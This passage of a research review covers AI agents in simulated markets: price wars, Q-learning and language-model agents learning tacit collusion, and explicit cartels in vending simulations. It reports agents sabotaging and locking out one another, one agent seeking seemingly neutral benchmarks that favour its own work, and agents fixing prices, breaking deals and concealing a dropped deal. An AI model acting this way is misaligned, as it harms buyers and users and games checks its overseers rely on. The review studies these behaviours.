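Competition for attention could also harm people without deception. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models social media accounts run by language models, each choosing which parts of the population to reflect. An account does better by appealing to large groups and worse by contradicting itself or resembling other accounts. At some equilibria every account ignores the same groups, and no account would gain by reflecting them on its own. The platform could change which groups the accounts ignore by changing how it ranks and promotes content, because their incentives depend on this.

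### Fighting harder than the principal would want

Price competition normally helps buyers, but agents can cut prices so far that nobody benefits for long. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates five firms, all run by the same language model, that sell the same product for 365 days. Each unit costs a firm $1, and each firm has overheads of $2 a day. About 30 customers a day each compare three firms and buy from the cheapest. If the firms shared these sales equally, each would need to charge about $1.33 to cover its costs before tax.

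Over three runs, 13 of the 15 firms that used Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 10 of the 15 that used GPT-5.4. They had undercut one another until they were selling below cost. The average price then ended up at about $3.42 with Gemini and $3.69 with GPT-5.4, because the few survivors could charge what they liked. None of the firms that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and their price settled at about $1.94. (In other simulations, agents have done the reverse and kept prices high together.)

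A firm that buys stock for $1 and sells it for less loses money on every unit, so on any single day it would do better to sell nothing. The only good reason to sell at a loss is to outlast the other firms and then raise prices. With 13 of 15 firms failing, that was a poor bet for most of the Gemini firms' owners. The Sonnet firms show that the market did not force the Gemini firms to make it, so the Gemini agents look more overeager than rational.

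Yet ordering restraint alone wouldn't reliably have saved an owner from bankruptcy, because customers buy from the cheapest firm they see. Karten and colleagues told some firms to keep prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When each customer saw only one firm, instructing three of the five was enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or below. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT-5.4 firms failed even with three firms instructed. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had the instruction. Training worked better than instructions. After the researchers trained a small model to keep its market stable, 68% of the untrained firms competing alongside it survived, up from none.

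In an Anthropic experiment, three agents sabotaged one another while rewriting the same program in different languages, a task at which only one could succeed. Anthropic ran it 120 times per model, for up to four hours each. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcibly shutting the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

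If only one agent stopped fighting, its user's job went undone and a rival finished, so fighting on made sense under a literal reading of its instructions. But the agents had quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when all of them were only following conflicting orders. A user who learned of the conflict could have resolved it with one decision, and few would have wanted hours of sabotage. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realized this, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

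The more capable models' behaviour was mixed. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked other agents out first and made peace afterwards. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test the three versions against each other, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions to honour the result. In one of these runs, the agent writing in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

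## How do simple learning algorithms come to charge high prices without communicating?

When the simulated Gemini firms undercut one another into bankruptcy, buyers got cheap goods while the price war lasted. Buyers lose when sellers stop undercutting. In *tacit collusion*, firms hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Economists have usually thought this is hard for people to do, but in simulations, simple learning programs often end up charging high prices without being told to. Researchers disagree about whether these programs have learned to collude or have just learned badly.

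### Why high prices can last

The standard setting is repeated Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices round after round. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 0.10 a unit to supply. Buyers take 1,000 units each period at any price up to 0.36. The cheaper seller gets all the sales, and sellers with equal prices split them. Prices move in steps of 0.013.

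If both sellers charge 0.36, each earns 130 a period. A seller that drops its price one step, to 0.347, takes the whole market and earns 247 that period. Undercutting increases a seller's earnings for that period whenever both charge more than 0.126. At 0.126 each earns 13, and a seller that dropped another step would take the whole market but still earn 13, so neither gains by changing its price.

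Repetition changes this because a seller can respond to a price cut, as the two sellers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can. Suppose both charge 0.36 until one of them undercuts, and then both charge 0.126 from then on. The *discount factor* δ, the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, now replaces the chance of another round. A seller earns 130 every period by keeping the price high, or 247 once and 13 a period afterwards by undercutting. Keeping the price high is worth at least as much when δ is at least one half.

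If the sellers charge 0.23 instead, each earns 65 a period, undercutting earns 117 once, and the threshold is again one half, as it is for every other price above 0.126. Sellers patient enough to keep the price at 0.36 could therefore keep it at any price between 0.126 and 0.36. This is an instance of the *folk theorem*, by which almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, if the players are patient enough.

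A seller with a small market share gains more by taking the whole market, so collusion among many sellers requires more patience. With *n* sellers and very small price steps, the threshold for the discount factor δ is 1 − 1/*n*, or 2/3 for three sellers and 0.9 for ten. Firms that reprice frequently can easily meet it. A firm that discounts the future by 5% a year and reprices daily has a δ of about 0.9999.

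The harder problem is coordination, because the sellers have to settle on one of many possible prices, and on a way of punishing price cuts, without talking to each other. The folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium they will reach, or whether they will reach one.

If welfare includes both buyers and sellers, the price of anarchy in this market is 1 even at a price of 0.36. Buyers purchase the same 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36, so raising the price to that level only transfers money from them to the sellers.

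### How Q-learning sets a price

The current debate started with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated a market where two copies of a program set prices against each other. The goods are similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller gets more of the sales but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The equilibrium price in a single round is about 1.47, and the sellers' joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92. Each program could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92. The discount factor was 0.95, well above the roughly 0.4 required to sustain collusion in this market if one price cut ends it for good.

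The programs used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error rule that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. A situation here is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 prices each there are 225 situations, and with 15 possible prices in each, the program's table has 3,375 entries. After charging price *a* in situation *s*, earning a profit π and arriving in a new situation *s*′, the program updates one entry:

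new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) · old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α · [π + δ · (highest *Q* in situation *s*′)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest evidence. The program has no information about demand and no model of its rival, and it treats the rival's last price as just part of the situation.

The term with δ lets the program learn how a price cut affects later profits. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and each earns about 0.323 a period. Earning that forever is worth 0.323/(1 − 0.95), or about 6.46. Cutting the price to 1.58 raises this period's profit to about 0.35. If the rival ignores the cut and both then charge 1.78 again, cutting is worth about 6.49 in total, slightly more than staying at 1.78. But if cuts have usually led to a few poor periods, the program's best estimate of the value of future profits after a cut might be only 6.2. The update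 then pulls the value of cutting towards 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.2, or about 6.24. That is less than the 6.46 from staying at 1.78, so the program stops cutting.

To fill in the table, the program must try prices that look bad. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, each program chose its price at random with a probability that started at 100% and decayed. In their main setting, about two-thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods and fewer than 2% after a million. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, usually after several hundred thousand to several million periods.

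### How high prices went

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a *profit gain*, which is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0% if the sellers earn what they would in a single-round equilibrium and 100% if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. For each of the 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed tested, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the main setting, which is the starting point for the variations below.

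| Change to the main setting | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two sellers) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Identical goods | above 77% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Sellers that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The figures for three and four sellers are notable because early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, although some later experiments did.

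The last row matters most for interpreting the others. Punishment does not deter sellers that barely value the future, so theory predicts competitive prices, and the gain was small. Rounding to the 15 available prices could by itself produce a gain of about 12%. When Calvano and colleagues removed the memory that let the programs react to a price cut, the gain was again only slightly above what rounding explains.

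### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers might have missed a chance to earn more by undercutting. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow the strategies they had learned.

When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own price in the next period. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.55, however large the forced cut had been. The program that had been forced to cut also priced at about 1.55 to 1.58 in that period, even when its forced price had been as high as 1.74. Both then raised their prices step by step and usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. Over 95% of forced cuts reduced the discounted profit of the program that made them, typically by 3–4%.

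The drop from 1.74 to 1.55 is the best evidence that this is punishment. Both prices fell further before rising, whereas a system that was simply returning to its resting point after a disturbance would have gone straight from 1.74 up to 1.78.

The programs learned strategies that restart cooperation from almost any starting point. In 92% of sessions, they returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible starting points. Unlike the sellers in the folk theorem example, the programs never learned to punish forever. While both are still experimenting, one of them will sooner or later cut its price by accident, and permanent punishment would then trap them in a price war.

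In about half of the sessions, each program's final strategy was a best response to the other's along the path they followed. In the rest, at least one program could have done better, but the average loss was only 0.2% of profit, so a cleverer rival would have found little to exploit.

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found similar behaviour in a market where sellers take turns setting prices. Each seller's price stays fixed while the rival responds, and the Q-learning programs react only to the rival's current price. When few prices were available, the programs often settled on high prices and punished price cuts to sustain them. As the number of available prices grew, they increasingly moved into cycles in which prices fell gradually and then jumped back up. These cycles were generally not equilibria, but they kept average prices above the competitive level.

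### Learned punishment or failed learning

Some Q-learning programs charge high prices even when punishment is impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes reported this in 2022 for programs with no memory and for programs that cared only about the current period. The goods in their market were identical, and the only equilibrium in both cases was to price at cost, but the programs settled on large margins.

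Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reproduced this and traced it to how the programs explore. Asker and co-authors had set every entry in the table far too high at the start. Each price then did worse than estimated when tried, so the program kept switching to others until its estimates fell to realistic levels, and then stopped experimenting.

Suppose, for example, that a unit costs 1, buyers pay up to 2, and both programs end up charging 1.80 and splitting the sales, for a profit of 0.40 each. Charging 1.70 would win the whole market and earn 0.70. But if a program tried 1.70 several times early on, when its rival happened to be charging less, it earned nothing each time, and its estimate of the profit from charging 1.70 fell below 0.40. The program therefore keeps charging 1.80 and never tries 1.70 again, which is the only way it could correct the estimate.

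Calvano and colleagues tested both ways of exploring in the same market, with 15 prices and 1,000 simulations for each setting. Without memory, programs that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never settled more than one step higher. Programs with inflated starting values stayed far above that price. A one-period memory did not help this second group, whose prices were high even when δ was close to zero. With memory, the random explorers' prices rose only as δ grew, and these programs eventually earned more than 80% of monopoly profit. Forced price cuts led to punishment among patient random explorers, but not among programs with inflated starting values that could not punish or had no reason to.

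Calvano and colleagues call the first result genuine collusion and the second spurious. In the spurious case, a seller could earn more by switching to a better program, and sellers who notice this will end the high prices. In the genuine case, no seller gains by switching alone. Buyers pay too much either way, so the distinction matters mainly for how long the high prices would last and what could fix them.

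Other studies found more ways exploration can fail. Banchio and Mantegazza studied memoryless programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, where the programs should learn to defect. With little random exploration, they can instead keep alternating between cooperation and defection, because each program changes only one estimate at a time and updates its estimate for defection more often. Abada and Lambin simulated firms that buy and store a good to sell later, and also attributed seemingly collusive results to imperfect exploration. A remedy in several of these studies is to update the estimates for all prices at once, by calculating what each would have earned. That requires information about demand that a seller may not have.

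Epivent and Lambin pointed out that the 2020 programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Calvano and colleagues accept that this is a puzzle, but note that some textbook strategies for collusion do the same.

### Would any firm learn this way?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, accept that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria but argue that it does so too slowly to matter to the firm. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a profit 100 periods from now is worth about 0.6% as much as the same profit today, and the programs need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. A firm that really had this discount factor would give almost no weight to the collusive profits at the end. If a period lasts five minutes, the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues report for one typical setting take about eight years.

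Den Boer and colleagues also object that the simulated sellers are too well matched. The sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and list of prices, start at the same moment, and stick with the algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule den Boer and colleagues tried outperforms it. In the researchers' view, getting real competitors to do all this would probably take an explicit cartel agreement, which competition law already forbids.

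Firms could shorten the wait by training their programs in a simulator first. Calvano and colleagues tested whether training carries over by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned was specific to their old partner. The gain then rose again and settled at a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original time. Calvano and colleagues also report that Frick found a more advanced kind of learning program that can learn genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning.

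The 2020 simulations show that a simple program can learn to punish price cuts without being told to. They are weak evidence that competing firms would reach the same result by using this program, and den Boer and colleagues conclude that it "remains to be seen" whether autonomous collusion is a real threat.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Many real pricing programs estimate demand from their own prices and sales, without tracking competitors. Wu and Zeevi (2026) ask in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* whether ignoring competitors leads to high prices and whether it is profitable.

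Simple learning algorithms can come to charge high prices because they underestimate how many buyers a price cut would attract. In one simulated market, a seller's average sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. The competitive price is then 1.56, and a cartel would charge 2.08. If the two sellers' prices always rise and fall together, each seller estimates its sales as 2.5 minus only 0.6 times its price, because whenever it cut its price its rival did too, and few extra buyers came. The best price under that estimate is 2.08, the cartel price. If the two prices vary independently, each seller correctly learns that a price cut brings in many buyers, and both end up at 1.56. Partial correlation leads to prices in between.

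Where prices settle depends on how much the sellers keep experimenting. Each seller in the model adds small random changes to the price it estimates is best. Wu and Zeevi prove that if these changes fade away over time, average prices can settle at many different levels, depending on chance. If the changes stay the same size, prices converge to the competitive level. In simulations where two sellers reduced their experiments at the same pace, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, no runs ended near the cartel price.

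Each seller has an incentive to leave the high-price outcomes. A seller that experiments much less than its rival generally keeps losing revenue it could have earned, so each is under pressure to experiment more. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its estimates does better still, whatever the others do. Once all sellers do this, prices converge to the competitive level without the cost of constant experimenting. By this account, high prices caused by ignoring competitors are fragile.

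The result does not extend to the collusion that Calvano and colleagues found in 2020. Wu and Zeevi's sellers choose the price that maximises their estimated revenue in the next period, so they cannot learn to give up profit now to avoid punishment later.

### Seven other learning rules

Bichler and colleagues tested seven alternatives to Q-learning in the market with identical goods described above, in which the competitive range ends at 0.126. Three learn only from their own profits: Exp3, which is designed for low external regret, BM-RM, which is designed for low swap regret, and UCB. Three more use the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. The seventh, PPO, is a widely used reinforcement learning method designed to earn high total reward over time. Each rule played every other rule and a copy of itself. Each of the 28 pairings ran for ten million periods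 and was repeated ten times.

In 25 of the 28 pairings, the market price ended in the competitive range. The exceptions were:

| Pairing | Final market price | Position between cost (0%) and ceiling (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCB against PPO | 0.166 | 25% |
| PPO against weighted fictitious play | 0.219 | 46% |
| UCB against UCB | 0.343 | 93% |

(*Weighted fictitious play* picks the best response to a weighted average of the rival's past prices, with recent prices counting most.)

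An upper confidence bound (UCB) program scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus, which is larger for prices it has tried less often, and charges the price with the highest score. It does not use the rival's prices, so it cannot punish the rival, and the high price that results when two copies of the program compete must come from failed learning. Each copy earned about 121 a period and could have earned about 230 by dropping its price one step.

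Klein summarises an explanation from Hansen, Misra and Pai, who had found the same effect earlier. When sales are not too noisy, two UCB programs collect nearly the same evidence, so they favour the same prices and try them at the same time. Because they always charge the same price, each sells to half the market. Each records a profit of 130 at 0.36 and 123.5 at 0.347, so the highest price looks best. Neither records the 247 it would earn by charging 0.347 while its rival charged more. Making the same choice at the same time hurt the GPT agents that crowded onto one road, but here it benefits the sellers at the buyers' expense.

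Klein suspects that small changes to the market might break this pattern, because they did in a similar simulation. Bichler and colleagues' results also suggest that the pattern depends on facing a rival that uses the same rule, since UCB ended up with competitive prices against five of the six other rules.

PPO's results show that planning ahead isn't enough to produce collusion. Like Q-learning, PPO can observe its rival's prices and aims for long-run reward, yet five of its seven pairings ended competitively, including the one against its own copy. Bichler and colleagues did not include Q-learning in this comparison, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Calvano and colleagues' 2020 result. The goods alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because Calvano and colleagues' programs also kept prices high when the goods were identical.

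Learning algorithms can take as long to reach competitive prices as collusive ones. When both rules calculated what every price would have earned, they reached the competitive range within 10,000 periods. Pairings in which neither rule did this took a median of 640,000 periods, or about six years at one price every five minutes, and BM-RM against itself took about four million periods. Den Boer and colleagues' objection that collusion takes too long therefore applies equally to the finding that these learners reach competitive prices. A real market may change after only a few thousand periods, and until then these learners are often still charging more than the competitive price.

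## Do language model agents keep prices high, and under what conditions?

A language model can set prices without first training in the market, so the objection that Q-learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods doesn't apply to it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning programs. Each run lasted 300 periods. Each agent could see both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. It did not know how demand worked or who its rival was. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, and did not mention coordinating or punishing price cuts.

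The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they told the agent not to take actions "which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the 1.92 that a cartel would choose, and total profits were close to a cartel's.

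The remark about selling more can't have given the agents new information, because agents with the first version gave the same answer when asked. A merchant choosing between the two texts would have little reason to expect one to lead to higher prices. Asking the model wouldn't help either, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, at a high reasoning setting.

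### Plans to avoid a price war

The agents wrote down their plans each period, so the researchers could look for the reasons behind their prices. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a cartel's markup over cost. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038.

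Because the researchers erased the other notes in both cases, the opposite results must come from the sentences themselves. The effect is small, so a wish to avoid price wars is one cause of the high prices but probably not the main one. Agents may also act on this wish without writing it down. The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 for agents whose instructions mentioned undercutting but by only 0.020 for the others, possibly because the others were already avoiding price wars.

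The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the first version of the instructions, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But the goods in this market are similar rather than identical, so ordinary competition would also produce a small cut in response. A seller that cared only about the current period's profit would answer a cut of 0.10 by cutting about 0.04.

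### What the agents can see

Bichler and colleagues show that the way a seller sets up a model can matter as much as the model. They used the market with identical goods from the previous section, where the competitive range ends at 0.126 and buyers pay at most 0.36. In one set-up, which followed Fish and colleagues' design, the model received a raw record of past periods, including the rival's prices, and chose a single price each period. The other set-up cost less to run because it called the model only every 25 or 50 periods. The model received a summary of its own results, without the rival's prices, and wrote a probability distribution from which a program drew each price.

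Buyers kept 15% of the surplus the market could have given them when two agents with raw records competed, and 95% when two agents with summaries competed.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the market with similar goods, running each variant five times. Asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price left prices at the cartel level. Hiding the rival's prices lowered prices roughly halfway to the competitive level, as did replacing the raw record with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further, and the full low-cost set-up left about 13% of the gap between the competitive and cartel prices.

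The agents' notes changed in the same way. When the agents had raw records and could see the rival's prices, 96–99% of the notes discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when the agents had only summaries and could not see those prices. Sellers in many online markets can see one another's prices, so showing them to the agent is an obvious choice.

One reason visibility matters, according to the theory of repeated games, is that punishment deters a seller from cutting its price only if the rival notices the cut. In the earlier example with identical goods, a discount factor of one half was enough to sustain high prices. If the rival notices a price cut only one time in ten, the discount factor has to be at least 0.91.

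In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had two copies of an open model set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. The model had 32 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The average price settled at 1.80 when both copies could see each other's past prices, and at 1.58 when only one could. In a typical run with one copy unable to see the other's prices, that copy stayed at 1.60 and the other settled just below it, at 1.55.

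### Patience and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues told each agent how much to value future profits. As theory predicts, prices were higher when agents valued the future more. Two agents told to use a discount factor of 0.95 charged 1.80 on average, which is 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. Two agents told to ignore the future charged the competitive price on average. A pair with one of each averaged 1.62.

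In a check with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, prices followed the theory less closely. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the cartel price. At that price, so many buyers leave that each seller earns only about a seventh of the extra profit a cartel could make. Two impatient agents averaged 1.05, barely above the cost of 1, although sellers who care only about today would still charge 1.47. The instructions seem to have pushed the agents towards high or low prices without making them calculate the best one. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion had a similar effect, lowering the patient pair's price to 1.04. Differences between the agents also mattered less with this model. Prices stayed 36% above the competitive level when only one agent was patient, and 42% above it when only one could see its rival's prices.

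Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows, but they measure every result against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price is lower and the cartel price is higher. The table uses the correct benchmark for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Cartel price | Average price reached | Above the competitive price |
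|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

With three agents, the price was exactly what a cartel would charge. With four, it was about as far above the competitive price as with two. Five agents did not settle on prices within 1,000 periods, but the lowest price among them at the end was still 15% above the competitive price on average. Agents took longer to settle when there were more of them, about 195 periods with two and about 542 with four.

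Bichler and colleagues found no steady decline in prices either. In single runs with identical goods, three agents with raw records repeatedly undercut each other and then raised prices again, ending at an average of 0.26. Four agents stayed at the 0.36 ceiling from period 74 onwards.

### Who raises the price and who profits

Competing shops may well buy pricing tools built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and the cheapest current model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Every combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, with reasoning off or at its minimum. The last column of the table shows the average share of a cartel's extra profit that the sellers earned.

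| Sellers' models | Average price (competitive 1.33, cartel 2.05) | Share of the cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT agents' share is negative because their prices drifted so high that many buyers left. Their prices did not settle in any run, and two GPT agents among four sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. Prices set by Claude and Gemini agents usually settled within the first 30 periods. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for a while before leveling off, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, prices stayed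 at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Gemini sellers raised the price, but DeepSeek and Claude sellers profited more from it. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Gemini sellers earned 59% of the extra profit a cartel would earn, and DeepSeek sellers earned 87%. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek did better than Claude, Claude better than Gemini, and all three better than GPT. Gemini sellers still earned more in the mixed markets than DeepSeek sellers did in markets of four DeepSeek sellers, where they earned only 24%.

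These high prices are probably not an equilibrium. When a rival newly undercut them after period 30, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. Lee calculates that a seller who dropped to 1.50 while three rivals stayed at the cartel price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a period. If the rivals responded as slowly to that cut as they did to the undercuts in these runs, it would be profitable, and the agents that never tried it were failing their principals. Lee did not test this by forcing a large price cut, the method Calvano and colleagues had used with Q-learning.

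In one of Bichler and colleagues' mixed runs, an agent that saw the raw record competed with one that received summaries and also saw its rival's prices. In the last 100 periods, the first agent always charged 0.36. The second matched that price two-thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, taking the whole market in those periods, and it earned 66% of the profit. The first earned about 87 a period, but could have earned about 206 by charging one step less, until its rival reacted.

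Mixing models does not reliably protect buyers from high prices. Lee compared two-model markets with single-model markets of the same models, but none of the differences is statistically significant after accounting for all seven tests. Lee's clearest result is that a market with all four models was more competitive than the average single-model market. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion one, the price was 1.78, almost the same as with two large models. Prices were lower when they paired the large model with a Q-learning program, only 2–8% above the competitive level, and the two reached no stable agreement in 1,000 periods.

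Sellers might also choose set-ups that keep prices low. Bichler and colleagues' low-cost agent took 71–72% of the industry's profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, because it adapted faster and undercut rivals while they were still experimenting. Agents with raw records did worse against algorithms that use the rival's prices to calculate what each price would have earned. One such algorithm priced a step or two below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent abandoned its high price, and prices fell.

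### Setting quantities instead of prices

In *Cournot competition*, firms choose how much to produce and the market price falls as total output rises, so they can collude by producing less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), GPT-4 agents chose both their output and how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs with two agents, average prices were between 110% and just over 180% of the equilibrium price, and some agents produced only half of the equilibrium quantity.

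The researchers argue that this was deliberate, partly because the agents' investment decisions were close to optimal. That is weak support, because investing the maximum was always the best choice, so it was easy to find. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs against an opponent that always played it, and in all three against one that always gave the best response to the previous period. The model could find the competitive output when its rival's behaviour led there, and failed only against a copy of itself.

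With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12–32% above the equilibrium. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. Like Lee's DeepSeek sellers, the smallest firm benefited most from a high price that others maintained.

*Institutional AI* (2026) studies firms that can divide a market between them. Two firms sell two goods, and each may have a unit cost of 40 or 50. If the price of a good is 100 minus twice the quantity sold, and one firm makes it for 40 and the other for 50, both supply it in equilibrium at a price of 63. If the higher-cost firm withdraws to concentrate on the other good, the lower-cost firm can charge 70. Buyers lose a third of their surplus, but total welfare falls by only about 3% because the cheaper producer makes everything.

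According to Lee's summary of the results, firms running models from different providers divided the market about as much as firms running the same model. A written ban on collusion did not reduce this division, in contrast to the GPT-5-mini result, so the effect of such a ban may depend on the model or the market.

### Agents that can make deals

In all the experiments so far, agents could communicate only through prices and quantities, so any collusion was tacit. When agents can send messages, they often collude explicitly. In Anthropic's simulated market, agents with a private channel had agreed price floors by the third round. In round 1, one of them had already written that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the niches. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs there were or how high prices went. These omissions matter most for the version without a channel,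 where agents matched prices to the penny through public listings. Sellers with the same costs would also match prices if they were competing, so the evidence for tacit collusion depends on how high the prices were.

*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers and a message channel. All the models tested used the channel to agree on price floors.

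The longest series of such tests comes from Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the company's Vending-Bench has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism describes an early run in which Claude formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

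Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may collude more because it engages more with other agents in general.

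The agents often broke their deals. In the latest round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, after the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

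If every customer went to the cheapest machine, a seller that kept the deal would earn about 22 cents per customer on average, while one that undercut the others by a cent would earn 64. Nothing in the simulation enforced the agreement, so the sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Yet buyers gained only a cent at first, and Sol's price was still 43% above cost.

According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5 in this round, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut it. Without being instructed to, Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This suggests that a model can do well by colluding and cheating in turn, which protects buyers much less than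 steady competition would.

### How far the simulations resemble real markets

Many of these results come from one artificial market. Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, Lee, and Bichler and colleagues (in their one-change-at-a-time tests) all used the demand formula from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study, mostly with the same numbers. In that market, the way buyers respond to prices never changes, and no seller enters or leaves. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when demand changed randomly, and the experiments with identical goods and with quantities show that the pattern isn't peculiar to one formula. But the models' training data may include descriptions of this market, and Fish and colleagues suggest that published work on collusion may teach models to behave this way.

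The markets are also small. Most have two to five sellers, and none has more than eight. Real sellers may face dozens of competitors, and the five-seller result suggests that agents would find it harder to settle on a price in such markets, though they still might not compete fully.

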